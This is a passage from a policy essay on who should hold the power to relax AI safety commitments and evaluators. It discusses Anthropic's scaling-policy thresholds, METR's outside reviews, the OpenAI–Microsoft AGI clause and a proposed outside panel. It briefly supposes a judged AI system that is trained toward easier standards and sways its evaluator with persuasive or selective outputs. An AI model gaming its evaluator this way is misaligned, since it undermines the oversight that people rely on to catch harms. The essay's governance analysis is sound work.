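The remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It makes a similar promise if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause in any circumstances. It also accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment, so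 it decides whether its own promise applies.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the power to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. If several companies adopt clauses like this, one company's relaxation can become the change of circumstances that justifies another's.

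The power to change a commitment's definitions can matter as much as the power to change the commitment itself. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the fifth version in less than five months, took effect on 8 July 2026. It revised the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which requires the rate of progress to roughly double. Under the revised wording, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

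METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

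There is no evidence that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the November filing suggests that it didn't. But Anthropic is subject to the threshold and also writes the definition. With an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2, a small change in the definition could determine whether the threshold is crossed.

The policy separates some powers inside the company. Staff can report violations anonymously, and a board member receives any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer and the chief executive propose amendments to the policy, which the board approves. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic created, but does not need its consent. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

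These amendment rules do not cover Claude's constitution, the public document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should think and behave. The policy commits the company to look for training that is out of line with the constitution, but it does not require the board to approve changes to the text. Because Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, a developer that freezes an evaluator based on it has to specify a dated version.

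Anthropic's critics doubt that its promises restrain it. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the center's own newsletter, reports more than 1,000 signatories. The news site The Next Web reported that the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

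Twelve days later, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not clearly require. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to the public release and limits on employees' use. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also described a pause in releases. Whichever account is right, Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether to extend it.

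The delay shows that a developer with full discretion will sometimes use it to be stricter. It may even profit from doing so, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. With a valve in place, the developer should still be able to suspend an evaluator or halt training without permission, but it should need someone else's agreement to adopt an easier standard.

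### An outside panel

Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to let independent experts decide whether circumstances had changed. A clause in their partnership would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed.

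The definition was too vague to settle a dispute over rights worth billions of dollars. According to press reports from December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Even with this threshold, someone still had to judge how much the systems could earn.

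OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and at first no panel had to confirm its declaration. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration OpenAI made. One party would make the claim and another would decide it, as under hardship rules. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so they would end even if the panel never acted.

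The arrangement lasted about six months. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the new wording that the clause no longer applies, which seems right, since an expert verdict would not now affect the payments.

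OpenAI said that the new terms gave both companies more certainty. A date is easier to plan around than a decision about a disputed concept, but it doesn't change with events. If OpenAI built AGI in 2027, it would still owe the payments in 2030. The companies could accept that because each had a say in the terms. Patients who rely on a medical chatbot have no say in an agreement between its developer and a panel, so the developer should not be able to remove the panel by a similar agreement.

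A panel also needs evidence, and most of it belongs to the developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive private data. They could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where checking it would be most useful.

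An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was written under stricter terms. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part, although it did neither. A reviewer that expects a veto may soften its conclusions without being asked. If a panel has the power to decide, giving the developer a veto would return that power to the developer.

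Anthropic's policy deals with some of these problems. Its formal outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar firms. They receive nearly unredacted reports, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but the company still decides what to do. Johnson reports that Anthropic has also placed evaluators from METR and other organisations inside the company with "employee-like access", which should give them better information but makes it harder for them to stay independent.

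### Courts, regulators, affected people and expiry dates

Courts are the most independent candidates. They can demand documents, and each side has a reason to expose weak points in the other's evidence. But they are slow, and a case needs a claimant with a legal right to enforce. The California court decided the dispute over Goodman's neon signs in 1944, after the wartime lighting ban had ended. An AI system may go through several rounds of training while a case is pending. Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing later whether the developer and the panel followed the procedure than to opening the valve.

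A regulator could act sooner and, if legislators gave it the power, demand evidence that a private panel can only request. It could also hold every developer to one standard, so that no company could justify relaxing its safeguards by pointing to a rival. Anthropic's policy describes third-party oversight of all leading developers as probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

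*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation along these lines. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Johnson reports that he suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, determine when a pause in training is warranted, which would require a new law. A regulator also has its own interests, because officials respond to elections and lobbying and may rely on the companies they regulate for expertise.

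The people affected by an evaluator know about harm that its owner may never see. A patient who took a banned painkiller on the chatbot's advice has better evidence of a problem than a monthly average provides. But patients see only the answers they receive, and many cannot tell when one is wrong. Patients might have rated the long, reassuring answers in the medicines example as highly as the AI judge did. A developer could also encourage satisfied users to campaign against a strict standard. One credible complaint should be enough to start a check, but the number of complaints should not decide the result.

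An expiry date requires no information and no decision-maker who might be misled or self-interested. A developer can still try to postpone it or delay awkward questions until it arrives. An expiry date also provides no early relief in an emergency and no new standard.

### Dividing the powers

| Candidate | Information | Interest | Speed | Main risk of manipulation | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
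| Judged system | Its own outputs | Training favours easier standards | Immediate | Selective or excessive reports | Report |
| Evaluator | Every output it scores, but little about later changes | None of its own | Immediate | Persuasive outputs | Flag cases |
| Developer | The most complete | Usually gains from an easier standard | Hours or days | Its choice of evidence and timing | Report, suspend and draft |
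| Outside panel | What the developer discloses | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Days or weeks | Missing evidence | Decide |
| Court | What the parties can prove | Little | Often years | Costly delay | Review the procedure |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | Political pressure | Weeks or months | Lobbying | Decide where the stakes are high |
| Affected people | Their own experience | Varied | Quick to complain, slow to organise | Campaigns | Report |
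| Expiry date | None | None | Fixed | Postponement | End the standard |

In the medicines example, the chatbot, the patients, the pharmacists and the company's staff could all raise an alarm. The company could then suspend the judge and immediately send the affected questions to a pharmacist. A panel of three outside pharmacists would decide whether to open the valve. The company would pay them for the whole year in advance and could not dismiss them. They would see the stored answers and scores without redactions.

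If the panel agreed that the AI judge was out of date, the company would draft the replacement, because the pharmacists probably could not build one. The pharmacists would test the draft on answers they chose themselves and could reject it, but they would not be allowed to write their own version. This resembles renegotiation followed by a court's approval, and it prevents any one group from both declaring the old standard obsolete and choosing the new one.

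The panel would matter most in October, when the company asked for a more generous judge before the expiry date. The company might argue that the change had an outside cause: patients had started asking simpler questions. If the company could rule on that argument itself, it could avoid the wait whenever it found a plausible outside cause. The pharmacists could compare the new questions with older ones and give both sets to an earlier copy of the chatbot. If the earlier copy still wrote long answers to the new questions, training would be the more likely cause.

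The company could still get around these limits by amending the valve, for example by replacing the panel after an unwelcome ruling. The panel needs the same protection as the clause that sent Iceland's fishing dispute to the International Court of Justice, so any change to who holds which power should take effect only after the current evaluator expires.
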